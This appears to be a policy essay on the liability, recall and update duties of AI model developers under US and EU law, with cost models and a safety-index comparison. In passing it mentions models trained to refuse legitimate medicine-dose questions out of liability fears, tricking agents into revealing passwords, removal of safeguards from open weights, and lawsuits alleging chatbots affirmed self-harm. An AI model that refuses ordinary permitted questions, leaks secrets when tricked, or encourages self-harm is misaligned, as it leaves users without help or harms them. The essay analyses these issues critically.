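Section 30120 of US transport law, printed in govinfo's *Title 49*, requires a carmaker to remedy a safety defect free of charge when the owner brings in the car. The carmaker can repair the car, replace it with an equivalent one or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair and doesn't do the job adequately within a reasonable time, it has to give the owner a replacement or a refund, so it gains from a cheap repair only if the repair works.

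A company that denies a defect may still have to pay for the fix. Under a related section, also on govinfo, if the Secretary of Transportation decides that a vehicle is defective, the Secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide the remedy.

The Secretary can exempt a company from this duty if the defect is inconsequential for safety, and the remedy need not be free if the first owner bought the car more than 15 years before the notice. Otherwise, the company must fix the defect at its own expense, and new software costs it less than a mechanical repair.

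### Harm to outsiders

A user who gets bad advice from a chatbot can stop paying for it, and may be able to sue. But if a criminal uses a model to break into someone else's computer, the victim may never learn which model it was. Economists call the victim's harm an externality, because it falls on someone outside the deal between buyer and seller.

Let B be the harm that a fix prevents and F its one-time cost. Let e be the share of that harm that would otherwise come back to the developer as lost customers, lawsuits or fines. The fix is worth buying for society when

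B > F,

but for the developer only when

eB > F.

The made-up fix from the earlier examples costs $5 million and prevents $65 million of harm. If e is 5 percent, the fix saves the developer $3.25 million, so the developer would lose $1.75 million by making it, even though society would be $60 million better off. The developer breaks even if e is about 7.7 percent.

Liability can close the gap. If courts make the developer pay for a share j of the harm to everyone else, the fix saves the developer

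(e + (1 − e)j)B.

If e is 5 percent, j needs to be only about 3 percent. Even a weak liability rule is enough because the fix prevents harm worth 13 times its cost. If the same fix cost $60 million, it would still benefit society overall, but the developer would have a financial reason to act only if it bore more than 92 percent of the harm.

Developers already face some of this pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that wrongful-death lawsuits against major AI companies have multiplied. The lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. These families can name the chatbot and may have the conversations, whereas a cyberattack victim often won't know which model the attacker used or have the attacker's conversations with it.

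Liability can also make a developer too cautious. A developer that would pay for the harm its model does but earn little extra for the good might train the model to refuse questions about medicine doses, even if nearly everyone who asks has a good reason. Any assessment of what is best for society should count the harm those refusals do, although nobody is likely to sue over it.

### Free riding on open weights

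Other companies can free ride on the developer of an open-weight model. They can serve the model and install the developer's safety fix without having paid to develop either. Because they have no development cost to recover, they can charge less than the developer.

Suppose ten companies, including the developer, host the same model, and a $5 million fix would save each $2 million in losses from complaints, lawsuits and departing customers. Together they would save $20 million, but none would gain by paying for the fix alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $500,000 and gains a net $1.5 million. A company that refuses to contribute gains the full $2 million if the others pay anyway, so each has a reason to wait.

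A company will still pay for the fix if it gains enough from it. A developer that runs the largest hosting service and would save $6 million will pay for the fix by itself, even though nine others benefit for free. A developer may also have enough reason to pay if customers pay it to test updates and help install them, or if it sells related products. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and sells cloud computing, so a fix that makes Qwen more attractive to businesses may bring it cloud customers.

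These sources of income don't always cover the cost of development. Z.ai, which publishes models and also sells access to them, spent more than ten times its revenue in the first half of 2025. Anthropic, which sells access to its models without publishing them, also spent more than twice its revenue that year. Z.ai's losses are therefore weak evidence of a free-rider problem, since young AI companies tend to lose money however they release their models.

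A developer can also protect its income by correcting the model on its own servers and publishing the corrected weights later, or never. This gives customers a reason to pay the developer instead of a cheaper host, but it leaves the fault in copies people have already downloaded.

Outside researchers don't need to recover their costs from customers. Han and Takahashi, who designed the training-free patch, work at a national research institute and could share their method without losing sales. Such research avoids the free-rider problem for the first version of a fix. It helps less with upkeep, because a researcher who has published a method has little reason to keep testing it on every new derivative for years.

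Publishing may also bring legal duties. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the EU's main AI law can apply to researchers who release their work on sites such as Hugging Face, and can hold them to the same requirements as companies like Meta and Google. These duties could apply to researchers who release a corrected model, most of whom lack the time and money to comply.

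Hosts could instead share the cost through an industry body, or a government could pay for fixes that mostly protect the public. A developer could also charge large hosts a licence fee. That would raise money from the companies that benefit most, but the model would no longer be free for everyone to use.

### Europe's new liability rules

European law moves some of the cost of harm back to producers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), manufacturers must compensate people for harm caused by a defective product, even if they took every care. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company can't use a contract to escape liability to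 an injured person.

Under the directive, only human beings can claim compensation, for death, injury, and damage to property or data. This includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't qualify by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it isn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

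A hospital therefore couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses from a cyberattack, though an injured patient might have a claim if a defective product contributed. Other national laws may cover some of what the directive leaves out.

In the example above, $61.75 million of the harm falls on people other than the developer. Suppose the directive covers only a tenth of that harm and victims recover half of the covered amount. The fix would then save the developer about $3.1 million in compensation, on top of the $3.25 million it saves anyway. Together these savings exceed the fix's $5 million cost, so even a directive that leaves out most of the harm could change the developer's decision.

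Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The manufacturer loses that defence if the defect comes from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and the product is still within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a hosted model normally stays within the developer's control while it is in service.

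The directive is weaker than the American duty to repair cars. It makes a manufacturer pay if someone is hurt because an update was missing, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to supply any updates. The company therefore has a reason to compare the cost of a fix with the compensation it might owe.

The preamble explains the rule on missing updates mainly in terms of cybersecurity, but the article refers to safety in general. A court may have to decide whether the rule covers fixes for problems such as bad replies to suicidal users. The answer would often make no difference, because a model that replies badly has usually done so since its release, and in that case the defence that the rule removes would not be available to the manufacturer anyway.

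Under the preamble, the rule on missing updates should not apply when installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, as when an owner ignores an update. A developer that publishes a fix for an open-weight model therefore has some protection against claims about unpatched copies. But a later fix doesn't remove liability for weights that were already defective at release.

The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and it has long been disputed whether that directive covers software. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, but a safety fix that only reduces risk would probably not count as one.

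Each member state must also pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and not all were ready in the last week before the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Germany had published its law on 27 October, while Austria had only a ministry's draft and no government bill in parliament. He expects the delay to change little in Austria's law because the directive leaves countries little room to vary its rules. He advises software companies to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

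### Five years of security updates

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of connected products to deal with security vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability.

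Five years is much longer than OpenAI and Anthropic kept the models in the earlier table available, which was 12 to 29 months. A developer could argue that its model needs a shorter support period because people won't use it for five years. That argument is harder to make for open-weight models, because people can keep using old copies for as long as they like.

A manufacturer may limit security fixes to its newest substantially modified version if users of older versions can switch for free and don't have to pay to adapt their hardware or software. A developer could therefore stop supporting an old model if its replacement ran on the same computers, but probably not if customers had to buy more powerful ones.

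The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets an attacker trick an AI agent into revealing passwords would probably qualify, while a tendency to flatter users would not. The act therefore makes some security fixes a required maintenance cost but leaves most of the safety fixes discussed so far to the developer's judgement.

One of its rules also reduces free riding. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maker and share any fix it has developed. So a company that fixes a vulnerability in an open-weight model it built into its product could have to give the fix to the model's original developer. The developer could then publish the fix, though the rule doesn't require that.

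### Free software and bare weights

Both laws leave out free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, even free software can count as commercial if the company uses it to make money from other products or services. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's non-binding guidance, adds that merely offering paid support separately is not enough to make the software commercial.

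The liability directive is less specific, but it also covers products that companies give away in the course of business. Januschewsky, who builds his own software tools, thinks the business context probably matters more than the price, though he isn't sure. If he is right, a developer that gives away a model to attract cloud customers may be liable for harm the model causes. The income that makes the developer willing to pay for fixes could then also be a reason it is liable.

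The directive also leaves unclear whether weights released alone are a product. It treats software as a product but not information, including "the mere source code of software". Like source code, weights do nothing until another program runs them. But they also determine what an AI system does, and the directive lists AI systems as software. Weights inside a finished product should count as a component, which the directive defines as any item, "whether tangible or intangible".

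The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, which doesn't fit AI models well because their weights are billions of numbers. The Act also applies only to products meant or likely to connect to a device or network. Taylor Wessing (2025) contrasts this with the AI Act, which covers models whether or not they are connected. The table gives the most likely reading of the two laws, but courts have not yet tested how they apply to AI models.

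| Case | Liability directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that a company sells | Applies | Usually not, unless it supports a product such as an app |
| Open-weight model inside a commercial product | Applies to the finished product | Applies if the product connects to a device or network |
| Weights alone, released as part of a business | Probably applies | Unclear |
| Weights alone, released non-commercially | Does not apply | Does not apply |

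In the second case, the company that sells the product can't blame the free model inside it. If the model's developer supplied it non-commercially, the injured person can claim from the seller but not the developer. CMS's *ai in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included* similarly says that under the Cyber Resilience Act, it makes little legal difference whether a business builds in a commercial AI service or an open model.

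### Do developers of hosted models take more care?

If free riding and weak control discourage spending on safety, developers of open-weight models should have worse safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index doesn't sort companies by release method, so the table uses the method each company is best known for. A score of 4 is an A.

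| Company | Best known for | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hosted | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Hosted | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Hosted | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Open-weight | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Open-weight | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | Hosted | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 0.33 | No |

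The four hosted developers average 1.90, and the five open-weight developers average 0.77. The division is rough because OpenAI and Google also publish some weights, but moving Meta to the other group hardly changes the gap.

The gap doesn't show that releasing weights makes a company careless. With only nine companies, one or two can change an average a lot. xAI, a hosted developer, scores lower than three of the open-weight ones. The companies also differ in other ways that could explain the result. The three highest scorers are large American developers with a lot of money to spend on safety, while three of the five open-weight developers are Chinese and work under different regulations. Companies might also keep their weights private because they already worry more about misuse.

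Some of the gap comes from what the index measures. One indicator is how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is very hard for any company that publishes its weights. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the four companies that didn't answer have the four lowest scores.

Z.ai and Alibaba are much further behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind on assessing and documenting risks than on current harms, a category that includes results on safety tests. For current harms, the two Chinese developers each got a C−, against a C for each of the two American companies. For risk assessment, they each got an F, against a C+.

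A better test would follow one company that publishes some models and hosts others, and compare how much it spends on correcting each after release. The index has no such figures.

### Who should answer for an altered copy

If one person removes a model's safeguards and another uses the altered copy to do harm, the victim could blame the original developer, the person who altered the model or whoever ran it. The EU has dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that European lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system.

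The best argument for holding the original developer responsible is that it decides whether to publish the model, and nobody can reverse publication. Before release, it can filter the training data, test how easily people can remove the safeguards, or keep the model on its own servers. It also knows that somebody will probably remove the safeguards. If it has to pay for the resulting harm, it will weigh that harm when deciding whether to publish. But it would also be paying for the acts of strangers, and might stop publishing models that do far more good than harm.

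The person who altered the model chose to make it more dangerous and was in the best position to test the result. The liability directive mostly reflects this view, because someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. According to Orrick, the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule. However, neither rule covers a hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free with no business purpose. Many uploaders are also hard to identify or couldn't pay much compensation.

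A modifier can escape liability under the directive by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. Someone who replaces a car's brakes can prove this if the defect is in the airbag. This is much harder to prove for a model, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once and affect behaviour unrelated to the training examples.

The case for holding operators responsible is that they control how people use the model. A company that runs an altered copy for customers can add filters, watch for misuse and shut the service down, and it earns money from every request. If it sells the model under its own name, the directive already treats it as a manufacturer. The case is strong for businesses, but holding the operator responsible does little to help victims of a criminal who runs a copy at home. The criminal is clearly to blame, but is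 unlikely to be found or to have enough money to compensate them.

Who should be liable probably depends on the fault. A developer should be liable for faults that were in the weights from the start, a modifier for removing safeguards, and an operator for harm that ordinary monitoring would have prevented. Many cases will involve more than one of these, and the directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover a share from the others.

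It is less clear whether an original developer is liable for changes that its licence allows. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the weights. Read literally, the directive could make a commercial developer responsible for many derivatives it has never seen. That reading would also make the separate rule for modifiers largely redundant for openly licensed products, so a court might well reject it.

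If nobody liable can pay, the victim may get nothing. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. A levy on AI companies could fund one, and developers would share the cost of harm from altered copies even when nobody could trace who altered them.
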